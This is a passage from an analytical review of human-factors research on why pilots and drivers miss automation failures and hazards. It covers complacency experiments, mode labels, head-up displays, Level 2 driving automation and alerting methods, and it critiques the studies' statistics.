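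An experiment could separate the three causes by varying the realism of the terrain, the type of guidance, and whether a briefing warned pilots that the display omits other aircraft and obstacles. Each pilot would face one unexpected hazard outside the cockpit. If the briefing alone removed most of the extra misses, airlines could address the problem through training and keep the tunnel's benefits. If the type of guidance mattered most, designers could give pilots more freedom to drift within the tunnel. The experiment would need about 128 pilots, 64 at each setting of each factor, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the pooled one (28% versus 52%). It would need more if each cause accounted for only part of that difference.

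## Does a more central display help people catch automation failures?

Two small experiments in the 1990s found that people busy with other tasks miss failures of an automated system even when its display is in the middle of the screen. The experiments can't rule out that location matters, and later eye-tracking research suggests that it affects how often people look at a display. But many people look at the right display and still don't act, and a better location does little to help them.

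### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people three tasks at once in a flight simulation on a desktop computer: keeping a drifting marker on target by hand, managing the fuel supply, and watching engine gauges that an automatic routine also monitored. When a gauge went out of range, the routine usually detected and fixed the problem. When it didn't, the person was supposed to notice and respond. Forty people took part in two experiments, each working for four 30-minute sessions.

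Some people supervised an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and they detected 33% of its failures. Others supervised a routine whose reliability switched between high and low every 10 minutes, and they detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was watching the gauges caught nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was.

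People caught nearly every failure in that last condition, which shows that they could read the gauges and knew what to look for. The result also counts against a simple decline in vigilance, which should have lowered detection even without the other tasks. The most likely explanation is that the tracking and fuel tasks drew attention away from gauges that didn't seem to need watching.

Identifying complacency requires a comparison with manual performance, which neither condition provides. May and colleagues made that comparison in another 1993 experiment. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than when they performed the task manually.

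People in these experiments knew the automation could fail and saw it fail repeatedly, so surprise can't explain their misses. Surprise might explain why a pilot misses a jet on the runway after dozens of uneventful approaches.

### Moving the automated display

In the 1993 study, the gauges were off to one side and the manual tasks were in the center. Real cockpits have a somewhat similar layout. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that designers gave the central positions to the instruments that pilots looked at most. The designers relied on a study by Fitts and colleagues, who recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and took frequent looks as a sign that an instrument was important. The psychologist Neville Moray later pointed out that pilots might look at an instrument often just because its pointer moves quickly. An automation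 display may hardly change for hours, so a designer who ranks displays by how often people look at them will place it toward the edge, even if it is important.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, put the gauges in the center. Twelve people who weren't pilots did the same three tasks in four sessions over two days. The automated routine caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions for six of them, and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. Monitoring was again poor when reliability was constant but not when it varied. The constant-reliability group didn't compensate by doing better on the other tasks, and didn't trade accuracy for speed. Singh and colleagues concluded that a central location can't prevent monitoring failures.

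That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. All 12 participants had central gauges, so there was no comparison group with gauges at the side. The experiment shows that the difference between constant and variable reliability persists when the gauges are central. The same pattern would have appeared even if central gauges had raised detection from 33% to 50% in one group and from 82% to 95% in the other. The only way to check whether central gauges help is to compare these results with those of the earlier study, which tested different people.

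A direct comparison between groups of six wouldn't have settled the question either. Such an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, central gauges would have to improve detection by about 45 points for the experiment to have that chance.

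The two groups also differed in how often the automation failed. The routine missed 12.5% of malfunctions at 87.5% reliability and an average of 28% when reliability alternated, so people in the alternating group had more than twice as many failures to find and more reason to look for them. The 1993 study was better balanced because constant reliability was high for some people and low for others.

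People still missed failures when Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the automated task on the tracking task, which required almost constant watching. The distance between the displays therefore can't fully explain the misses. The result fits the object-based theory of attention, but clutter from the overlap may also have offset some of the benefit of moving the displays together.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports an experiment in which 11 qualified pilots did a tracking task, monitored systems and responded to targets. When automation took over responding to targets, the target display moved close to the systems-monitoring display, far from it or to a neutral position. The researchers expected the close position to work best because the two displays now served similar functions.

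Pilots tracked more accurately and responded faster with the automation, but the predicted advantage of the close position did not appear. The researchers still argued for it because the automation improved both performance and workload only in that position. This is weak support, because with 11 pilots an improvement can easily reach statistical significance in one position and just miss it in another even when the two hardly differ. The reported results also don't include how many automation failures the pilots caught.

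### Where people look when automation is helping

Even a central display can lose attention when automation takes over part of the work. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts, in which two aircraft come too close together. The aid improved performance and reduced workload when it was accurate, but if it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

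The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. The display was as easy to see and reach as before, but the aid gave controllers less reason to search it. The eye movements don't prove that looking less caused the misses, because a tired controller might have looked less and also understood less from each look. Still, the eye movements fit the complacency experiments well.

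In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise three automated displays in a simulation of unmanned-aircraft control. The automation was right 70% of the time on one display, 85% on another and 95% on the third. People looked at all three about equally throughout, and their ability to detect failures hardly depended on a display's reliability. Foroughi and colleagues suggest that people trust or distrust the system as a whole instead of judging each display separately.

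People failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse overall when their workload was high. People can check a false alarm because it appears on the display, but to catch a miss they have to search the underlying information without any prompt. Making alerts easier to see would therefore help with false alarms but not with misses.

People can miss an event even when it is in the center of their view. Kennedy analyzed data from NASA's Langley Research Center on 60 non-pilots in a simulated landing. Twenty flew by hand, 20 steered while the automation controlled their speed, and 20 only watched for deviations from the planned path and speed. About 10 seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The experimenters had planned its route to cross the point where people would naturally be looking.

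| Condition | Failed to notice the truck | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 12 of 20 | 25.3 |
| Partial automation | 4 of 20 | 35.0 |
| Manual control | 8 of 20 | 40.1 |

Only the difference between full and partial automation is statistically significant, so the data don't show that partial automation is better than flying by hand, as Kennedy had predicted. People rated their workload lowest under full automation, so high workload can't explain the misses there. They may have been paying too little attention to the task, which would fit the pupil measurements. Pupils widen with mental effort, and with each extra millimeter, the odds of missing the truck were about a quarter as high. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 86%.

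The truck was a hazard outside the aircraft, not a failure of the automation, and everyone was seeing it for the first time. The experiment therefore resembles the studies of jets on the runway more than the complacency experiments. Steering may have helped because it gave people a reason to keep studying the touchdown point, whereas people with full automation may have been looking there without needing any information from it.

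### Labels that pilots see but don't act on

Airliners display the state of the autopilot in a central place. On a Boeing 747-400, labels along the top of the main flight display, directly in front of each pilot, show which modes are controlling the aircraft's speed, direction and height. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a realistic simulator. The pilots checked basic readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often failed to confirm modes they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own.

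In one part of the flight, the experimenters put the aircraft in the wrong mode for its coming descent. It was cruising in "VNAV ALT", which would keep it level, but needed to be in "VNAV PTH" to start down the planned path. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 looked at the "VNAV ALT" label and did nothing. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level.

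A more prominent label could have helped at most the seven pilots who neither looked at it nor corrected the mode, and it would probably have helped fewer. If all four pilots who corrected the mode had looked at the label, then 13 pilots looked and 31% of them corrected the mode. At that rate, getting the other seven to look would have led only about two more to correct it.

Looking at the letters may not have been enough, because the pilots may not have registered them or known what they meant for the descent. Sarter and colleagues asked the pilots how the modes worked and found gaps in their understanding. Mumaw and Billman also cite an experiment by Casner and Schooler (2015) in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered while they were supposed to be monitoring. A pilot can also look at one thing while thinking about a radio message. Moving the labels would not help with these problems, though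 clearer labels and better training might help with some of them.

### Moray's objection

Moray objected to treating missed failures as evidence of complacency. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), he argued that seldom checking reliable automation may be sensible, because every look takes time away from other work. Even someone who follows the best schedule will miss failures that come and go between looks. To identify complacency, researchers need to know how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray used "skepticism" for looking more often than necessary and "eutactic" for looking at the best rate.

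The same reasoning applies to attentional tunneling. In the earlier altimeter example, if drifts were 100 times rarer, the best interval between glances would increase from 20 seconds to 200, just as it did when drifts were 100 times less harmful.

The 1993 experiment partly addresses this argument. In the constant-reliability group, the automation failed often for some people and rarely for others. In the variable-reliability group, everyone's automation alternated between those two failure rates, so failures were about as common in both groups on average. If people had only been adjusting to how often the automation failed, the groups' detection rates should have been much closer than 33% and 82%. Moray's supporters could answer that changing reliability gives people a good reason to keep checking, because what they learned 10 minutes ago may no longer be true.

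Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate the best schedule for looking at the tasks in a flight simulation. Their model, described in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a penalty to the way people divide their looks among the tasks. According to the model, people should look at the automated task equally often whatever its reliability.

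This seems to contradict Moray's argument, but a made-up example shows how it can happen. Suppose each fault appears on a gauge for only 10 seconds. Someone who looks every 10 seconds catches every fault, so looking more often gains nothing. Someone who looks every 20 seconds spends half as much time looking and catches half as many faults. It is therefore best to look every 10 seconds if looking is worth the effort, and never to look if it isn't. Reliability determines whether looking is worthwhile, but it doesn't change the best interval. The altimeter example works differently because a drift lasts until someone notices it, and the harm grows with time.

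When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had a less efficient pattern of looking, so their monitoring wasn't as good as Moray's argument allows for. But it became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people come to trust the automation. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

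Calculations like these depend on how much a missed fault matters compared with, for example, a tracking error. An experimenter can set penalties for each in points or pay and tell participants the amounts. Otherwise, participants may look at the gauges less because they think tracking matters more, which is hard to call a mistake.

Missed failures are no less dangerous under Moray's argument, which can also be used to estimate how much a better location could help. Moving a display closer makes it easier to look at. If a glance at the altimeter took half as much effort, the best interval between glances would fall from 20 seconds to 14. When drifts are 100 times rarer, it would fall from 200 seconds to 141. As in the SEEV example, people should look at a closer display more often, but still not often if it hardly ever shows a problem.

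### What a better location can fix

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter measured how the arrangement of six dials affected where people looked. Eighty-six students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. The dials' bandwidths, the highest frequencies at which their pointers fluctuated, ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second. In theory, a person who tracks a pointer by looking at regular intervals has to look at least twice per cycle of its highest frequency. Tracking all six dials this way would take at least 2.4 looks per second, slightly more than the students managed.

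When the two fastest dials were in the middle, how much the students looked at each dial matched its speed more closely. They caught 52.9% of crossings with this arrangement and 48.1% with the one that should have required the most eye movement. This difference is small, and the layout may not have caused all of it, because each arrangement appeared in only one video with its own pointer movements. Detection also did not fall steadily as the arrangements became more demanding.

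The slowest dial is the best stand-in for reliable automation because it needs the least attention. Students looked at it about once every 8 seconds when it was in a corner and about once every 4 seconds when it was in the middle of the top row. Yet in the middle position they caught only 16% of its crossings, the lowest rate for any dial in any video. Eisma and colleagues counted a key press only if it came within half a second of the crossing, and the exact moment may be hard to judge when a pointer moves slowly, so the students may have noticed more than 16% of these crossings. The central position clearly made students look at the dial more often, but it did not ensure that they responded correctly.

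The students also chose where to look partly by what the pointers were doing. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked at fast pointers more often than slow ones. They may have picked up some of this information through peripheral vision. If so, a nearby display could help even between looks, if a failure makes something move. It would help less when a mode label changes by only a few letters or when a failure leaves the display unchanged.

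A better location can therefore help people who would check a display if checking took less effort. It doesn't give them a reason to check automation that has worked well so far, or help them understand what a reading means. Experience doing the task manually may help more. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same three tasks as the complacency experiments but returned the gauges to manual control for 10 minutes partway through. One group did this manual work regardless of performance, and another did it only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both groups caught more failures after the automation took over again. The manual work may have reminded them how often the gauges went wrong, or it may have broken their habit of ignoring the gauges.

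## What happens with head-up displays and partial automation in cars?

Drivers who are reading a head-up display (HUD) miss more of what happens on the road than drivers who are only driving. It is less clear whether they miss more than drivers reading a panel or a phone, because few experiments compare these displays when something surprising happens. With partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, some drivers crash into an obstacle while looking straight at it, apparently because they expect the car to avoid it.

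Aviation results don't carry over directly to cars. Ben Morrison, a researcher quoted in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, says that pilots may have several minutes to find a problem, work out its cause and take control, whereas drivers have seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers 88 feet every second. Pilots also train extensively on new automation, while drivers can start using it without any training.

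Car HUDs, first sold in 1988, also differ from aircraft HUDs. *Head-Up Displays and Distraction Potential* (Russell, Radlbeck and colleagues, 2023) reports that car HUD images typically appear 2.5 to 4 meters away, so drivers, unlike pilots, have to refocus between the symbols and the scene. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) adds that pilots mostly look out at sky and cloud, whereas drivers are surrounded by fast-moving objects. Pilots often use a HUD as their main source of information, with symbols that match the runway or horizon, while drivers are more likely to use one for secondary information, such as text that doesn't correspond to anything on the road.

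### Reading text on a head-up display

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard tested 24 people in a real car on a closed highway. The drivers followed another car at 35 mph from 150 meters behind, with no other traffic. They had to call out whenever they saw the lead car's central brake light, which came on for about two seconds, a child-sized mannequin beside the road, or a small gray target in the same place. During most of these events, they were also reading text messages aloud from the head-up display, in chunks of one, two or three lines. Each driver encountered 24 events. Of the 576 in total, drivers missed 42 and responded late to 18.

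| Text on HUD | Missed | Late | Missed or late (of 144) | Odds of timely detection without text, relative to this condition (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3.5% | – |
| One line | 9 | 5 | 9.7% | 3.0 (1.1 to 8.8) |
| Two lines | 14 | 5 | 13.2% | 4.5 (1.6 to 12.5) |
| Three lines | 15 | 7 | 15.3% | 5.4 (2.0 to 15.0) |

The odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. Without text, drivers detected 139 events in time and failed to detect 5 in time, a detection rate of 97% and odds of about 28 to 1. With one line of text, they detected 130 and failed on 14, a rate of 90% and odds of about 9 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore roughly 3, but this does not mean that drivers were three times as likely to detect an event without text.

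Reading clearly made detection worse, but the effect of longer text is uncertain. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard conclude that detection fell as the text got longer, yet none of the differences between one, two and three lines was significant. The intervals in the table may also be too narrow, because the regression appears to treat each driver's 24 events as independent.

The brake light accounted for 35 of the 60 errors, and drivers never missed the mannequin entirely. The researchers had predicted that drivers would detect a child better than an unimportant target, but the mannequin was 1.2 meters tall and the target was only 18 centimeters, so size could explain the difference. The brake light was also visible for much less time than the roadside objects, which stayed in view until the car passed them. Drivers took an average of 7.3 seconds to read a three-line message, so the light could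 come on and go off before they finished.

Eye trackers recorded where drivers were looking during 55 of the 60 errors. In 33 of these, the driver looked at the object but never reported it. In 17, the driver looked but responded late, and in five the driver did not look. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard classify the 33 cases as inattentional blindness, and 29 of them involved the brake light.

Inattentional blindness is a doubtful label for the brake light. The HUD text overlapped the driver's view of it, and a look counted if the eyes rested on the light or a small margin around it for a tenth of a second. A driver reading a word in front of the lead car could therefore count as having looked at the light. The drivers were also watching for these objects, whereas inattentional blindness normally means missing something unexpected. Even so, a camera that only checks whether a driver's eyes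 point at the road would have detected no problem in most of these cases.

The experiment measures the harm from reading but can't isolate the effect of the HUD, because nobody read the same messages on a phone or a panel. It also provides little evidence about surprises, because the drivers knew what to look for, had a practice lap and saw the same three objects repeatedly. Surprise would probably have made them slower. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite a review by Green, which found that drivers take about twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as anticipated ones. The participants were also driving by hand, so the results don't show how well people supervise automation.

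### A box on the road and a braking car

In a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Russell and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared displays during a real surprise. Their 48 drivers used a car with a factory-fitted HUD about 4 degrees below the line of sight, a phone on the windshield about 14 degrees below, and an ordinary instrument panel about 29 degrees below.

On public roads, an experimenter occasionally asked drivers for the car's speed or compass direction. Drivers looked at the HUD for 30% of the time they took to answer, compared with 42% for the phone or the panel. They took a little over two seconds to answer with every display, so they looked away from the road for roughly 0.3 seconds less with the HUD.

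When drivers had no question to answer, they looked at the HUD 11% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the phone and 5.8% for the panel. The difference between the HUD and the panel was significant, but the difference between the HUD and the phone did not meet the researchers' corrected threshold for significance. Drivers may have looked at the HUD more because doing so took little effort or because it was new to them.

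Drivers followed a truck on a closed road at about 40 mph. The experimenter asked 36 of them to read a display silently and report its eighth character, and the truck unexpectedly dropped a cardboard box while they were counting. The other 12 were just driving when the box fell.

| What the driver was doing | Looked forward | Braked or swerved |
|---|---|---|
| Just driving | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
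| Reading the HUD | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Reading the phone | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Reading the panel | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Reading any of the three displays made drivers less likely to react to the box. Of the 36 readers, 13 reacted, compared with 11 of the 12 who were just driving (p ≈ 0.002, exact test). Russell and colleagues found no significant difference among the displays and concluded that the HUD was just as distracting as the others, but their groups were too small to establish that. Because five HUD readers reacted, the difference between the HUD and the panel would have been significant only if either none or at least 11 of the 12 panel readers had reacted.

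At least six of the HUD readers looked forward but neither braked nor swerved. Some may have looked without noticing the box, which had low contrast against the road. Others may have looked up too late, since they were about two seconds behind the truck and took an average of 2.3 seconds to look up. The test also doesn't show whether a HUD holds drivers' attention by itself, because these drivers had been asked to read it in a task that Russell and colleagues designed as a worst case.

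In *Hit the Brakes!*, Smith and colleagues (2020) varied the height of a HUD in a driving simulator. Twenty people followed a lead car, and those with a secondary task did it on a panel or on a HUD at one of three heights. After several uneventful drives, the lead car braked unexpectedly during a task. All the drivers using the panel glanced back at the road frequently, but those using the HUD were inconsistent. According to de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, drivers were more likely to hit the lead car when the HUD was in the middle of the windshield.

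This resembles the finding from NASA's Ames Research Center that people followed a path less accurately when a readout lay directly over it. A driver reading text in front of the lead car may feel that they are already watching the car, whereas a driver looking down at a panel knows that the road is out of view and has a reason to look back. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard also cite studies in which drivers stayed in their lane better with graphics near the center of their view, so the best position for routine steering might also be the one where drivers are most likely to miss a sudden stop.

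The evidence for that reversal is thin, however. Smith and colleagues analyzed their data qualitatively and had 20 participants, about five for each of the four display positions. With groups of five, a difference between three crashes in one position and none in another would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.17). Fadden and colleagues found a similar reversal in their pooled aviation results, which rest on more data.

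### Warnings on the windshield

A HUD can also alert drivers to a hazard. Niu, Gao and Shi (2024), in *Are Warnings Suitable for Presentation in Head-Up Display?*, combined results from 33 articles. Drivers reacted faster to a warning on a HUD than to one on a panel, but more slowly than to a vibration. HUD warnings had no significant advantage over sounds in general. They did better relative to other warnings when the situation was not critical, or when the symbol showed the specific hazard.

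A larger meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time* (2025), pooled 308 studies from 60 articles on warnings of all kinds, not only those on HUDs. On average, sound warnings shortened response times by 0.98 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.61. If drivers' response times had a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, a sound would save about 0.29 seconds, or 26 feet at 60 mph. The true average could be a third of that or over one and a half times as much.

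The advantage of sound and vibration makes sense for urgent warnings, because a driver can notice them while looking anywhere. A driver has to be looking roughly toward the windshield to see a HUD warning, but the warning can show where the hazard is. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which drawing boxes around pedestrians or braking cars made drivers less likely to miss them. All of these warnings require the car to detect the hazard first.

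### Takeovers after an alert

Engineers call partial driving automation "Level 2". The driver has to watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching and do something else until the car signals them to take over.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* distinguishes two situations in which a driver has to intervene. At a system limit, the car reaches a situation it was not designed to handle, issues a takeover request and switches the automation off. In a system failure, the automation still appears to be active and gives no warning, but it doesn't respond properly to the road. In both situations the driver has to work out what is happening and what to do, but in a system failure the driver also has to notice that something is wrong.

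Much of the research on HUDs in automated cars concerns the first situation, in which the car asks the driver to take over. For example, *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* studies how the form and timing of a takeover display affect where drivers look in a Level 3 car. After a request, drivers have to shift their attention to the road, rebuild their understanding of the traffic and choose an action. A good display might speed up each of these steps, but the driver already knows from the request that a takeover is necessary.

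Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, tested a head-up display as part of a larger alert system. The display described upcoming situations, such as a highway entrance, and how the car would handle them. If drivers ignored the road or had to take over, the system sounded a chime, explained the situation aloud and vibrated the seat. The comparison system gave alerts based only on how long the driver had looked away. Seven people used both systems in a simulator while doing tasks on a tablet.

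In the seconds before a takeover, drivers using the HUD system watched the road 77% of the time, compared with 58% with the simpler system. They also reported more trust and better awareness of what was coming. But while the automation was driving, they looked away from the road 60% of the time, compared with 52% with the simpler system. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that drivers may have felt comfortable looking away because they trusted the automation more. The two systems also had different rules for when to issue an alert, which could explain some of the difference.

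These results are only suggestive. The tests on the questionnaires treated seven people's answers to many questions as independent observations, which exaggerates the statistical significance of the results. The HUD was also one of several changes, so its separate effect is unknown. Still, the pattern raises a concern about systems that prepare drivers well for announced takeovers. Drivers who learn to wait for an alert may be looking away when a failure comes without one.

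### Failures without an alert

In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues tested 20 people on a simulated highway where cars drove themselves in closely spaced groups. They rode one second or a quarter of a second behind the car ahead, or at the front of a group. In an emergency, the automation failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 10 centimeters from another car. Half the drivers took over, but the other half did not respond at all, as de Waard shows in a later set of slides, *Automatisch rijden*.

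With 20 people, the true share who would fail to respond could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The participants had also learned that the automation followed other cars very closely, only a quarter of a second behind, which is 22 feet at 60 mph. A shrinking gap may therefore not have looked like a fault at first. Yet they rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment, so at least some of those who did nothing had probably noticed the danger and were waiting for the automation to act.

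The system in that experiment was designed to control the car fully on a special highway. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, instead studied drivers who were responsible for supervising the automation. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 people. After about 30 minutes of nearly faultless automated driving, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not react to it.

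Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%, 95% interval about 18% to 39%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities prevented the crashes. All the drivers who crashed had high trust in the automation, and some of them never put their hands on the wheel.

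Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. On this view, the drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. This doesn't fit the definition of attentional tunneling well, because nothing else was holding their attention. The drivers were more like the 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing. Some may also have hesitated because the object was a garbage bag, which is less obviously dangerous than a car.

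Even in less extreme cases, drivers can look at a hazard promptly but respond to it late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare drivers who steered by hand with drivers who supervised automation. With automation, drivers braked or steered later and had less time left before a collision. But the researchers found little sign that automation delayed drivers' first look at a hazard. The only significant effect on first looks was in one event, and they suspect it was due to chance.

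As with the 747's mode labels, a better display position can't help a driver who is already looking in the right place. The display would have to show that the car will not avoid the obstacle.

### Showing what the car detects and plans

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested displays designed to do this. Forty-eight drivers each supervised simulated Level 2 automation with one of four HUDs. One drew colored boxes around the road users and objects the car had detected. Another drew a green line showing the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds. A third showed both, and the fourth showed neither. Half the drivers saw the route by day and half at night.

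Each driver was due to meet six hazards that the automation would not avoid, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. No alarm sounded, but drivers could detect the failure from the HUD. The version with boxes might show no box around the pedestrian, while the version with the planned path might show the green line running straight through the pedestrian. The missing box is probably harder to notice, because the driver has to find the pedestrian without help from the display and then realize that the box isn't there.

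Drivers failed to take over in 32 of 218 recorded events, or 15%. The type of HUD had no significant direct effect on whether they took over (p ≈ 0.18). Lighting and visibility mattered much more. The odds of a takeover were about one-fifteenth as high at night as by day. A driver who would take over in 95% of daytime failures would therefore do so in about 56% of failures at night. The odds were about nine times as high when the hazard was visible from the start as when it was hidden at first.

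The lack of a significant difference between displays is weak evidence that they are equally good. Only 12 drivers used each display, and Wang and colleagues calculated that the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of display type. They also cite an earlier experiment in which showing the planned path on the windshield improved takeovers during failures without an alert. The reported number of events is also puzzling, since 48 drivers with six events each should give 288.

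The displays did change drivers' sense of awareness and their trust. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than those who saw neither boxes nor a path, with ratings ranging from 2.3 to 7. Adding the planned path removed most of this benefit, perhaps because the extra symbols competed for attention. But the path raised trust by about 16 points alone and 21 points with the boxes, compared with an average rating of 46.

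Wang and colleagues argue that the displays make drivers more likely to take over by improving their awareness. Drivers who rated their awareness higher did take over more often. However, they gave these ratings after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over. A driver who had just braked for a pedestrian would naturally report having been aware of the situation. Taking over could therefore have raised the ratings, and a statistical model of the same data can't rule this out.

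Drivers also had reason to expect the failures. They practiced one before the experiment began, and the simulator paused after each takeover for questions about it. After two or three failures, anyone would expect more. The experiment therefore tested how people find faults they are looking for, whereas Victor and colleagues tested people who had seen half an hour of good driving.

Testing a HUD under those conditions, with one surprise per driver, would take many more people. Researchers would need about 130 drivers with the display and 130 without it to have an 80% chance of showing that it halves the 28% crash rate. They should also measure trust, because the planned path made drivers trust the automation more even though it was failing, and in the test-track experiments the drivers who crashed were the most trusting. If the path looks reasonable for half an hour, drivers may stop checking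 it against the road and miss it running through an obstacle.

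## Which display changes help people notice what they are neglecting?

Vibration against the skin and large signals at the edge of vision help busy pilots notice changes in their automation. Marking what has changed helps people returning to a display after an interruption. Most of this evidence concerns events that people had been told to look for, so it is less clear how well these remedies work for a complete surprise. Highlighting some events can make people more likely to miss others.

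Scene-linked symbology, described earlier, is meant to keep symbols and scene from competing for attention. The remedies below mostly interrupt attention after it has settled on one thing.

### Stronger visual signals

On many airliners, a green box appears around a mode label for about 10 seconds after the automation changes mode. Pilots often miss the box, even though a new object usually draws the eye of someone looking elsewhere.

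Nikolic, Orr and Sarter studied the reasons in a 2004 experiment. According to Wickens and colleagues, people had to notice simulated mode changes on displays that varied in clutter, layout and how much the change stood out. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the same three researchers also found that people detected significantly fewer new objects when the background was moving and contained objects of a similar color. Modern cockpit displays usually have both features, so a box that stands out on a blank screen is much less obvious there.

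Wickens and colleagues used these results to tune their N-SEEV model, including its 7.5-second limit. The tuned model's predictions correlated above 0.95 with both miss rates and noticing times. Because the participants expected the changes, the experiment doesn't show how often people miss unexpected ones.

A conspicuous alert can therefore still fail, because whether people notice it also depends on their task and the rest of the display (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*). In related experiments, Steelman-Allen (2011, *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*) had people steer along a flight-path tunnel while watching for alerts away from the center. She recommends placing critical but rarely expected alerts near the central display and away from anything that moves. This can be hard in a cockpit, where the central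 display is full of moving scales and symbols.

Another option is a signal that pilots can detect without looking at it. Peripheral vision is poor at reading labels but good at detecting motion and changes in brightness. *Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) compared the standard mode labels with a more conspicuous version and a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern aircraft and had to report mode changes they hadn't commanded. With both new displays, pilots detected more of these changes and responded faster, and the displays interfered with other visual tasks no more than the standard labels did.

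The color of the signal showed which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. According to Sarter, pilots misidentified only one of the 576 changes presented with the new displays. They could therefore tell the kind of change before deciding whether to look at it, which a plain flash would not allow.

However, pilots using these displays still missed many changes when they were busiest. Stress and heavy workload can narrow the area of vision that people use, so they may miss a peripheral signal just when they are absorbed in another task. Sarter cites evidence that this narrowing affects experienced pilots less than other people. If so, the displays might work less well for operators without a pilot's training.

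### Touch and sound

Touch signals don't compete for visual attention. In a 1999 study, Sklar and Sarter used small vibrating devices on pilots' wrists to signal mode changes in the same kind of simulator. Sarter reports that pilots detected nearly all the changes, even while managing the automation, which was the most demanding task. They responded faster than pilots who received visual signals, without getting worse at flying or at spotting traffic. Vibrations on the inner and outer wrist stood for different changes, and pilots confused them in 7 of 168 cases (4%).

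This is the best detection result of any remedy here, but the pilots knew what the vibrations meant and felt them repeatedly. Sarter also cites research showing that people respond faster to a signal that arrives through the sense they expect, and do worse when it arrives through another. An operator who sees visual alerts all day and feels one vibration a year might respond less well than these pilots did. Still, vibration also did better than head-up warnings in the pooled driving experiments described earlier.

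Sound can also reach someone who is looking elsewhere, but it can disrupt what they are doing. In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance* (Helleberg and Wickens, 2003), 15 flight instructors flew a simulator while watching for other aircraft. Instructions from air traffic control arrived as text, synthesized speech or both, and the pilots had to read them back.

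| Format of instructions | Average time to spot traffic | Errors in reading back |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 s | 3% |
| Text and speech | 34 s | 4% |
| Speech | 38 s | 10% |

Pilots also flew most accurately with text. They spotted 79% of the other aircraft, with no significant difference between formats.

Speech caused problems partly because pilots had to take notes. They spent about 14% of their looking time on the clipboard, compared with 11% on the text display. But note-taking doesn't explain why they held their heading and altitude less accurately with text and speech together than with text alone. They divided their looking time almost identically in those two conditions, so Helleberg and Wickens conclude that the speech interrupted their flying. The four-second difference between these conditions in how quickly pilots spotted traffic could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16, calculated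 from the reported standard errors).

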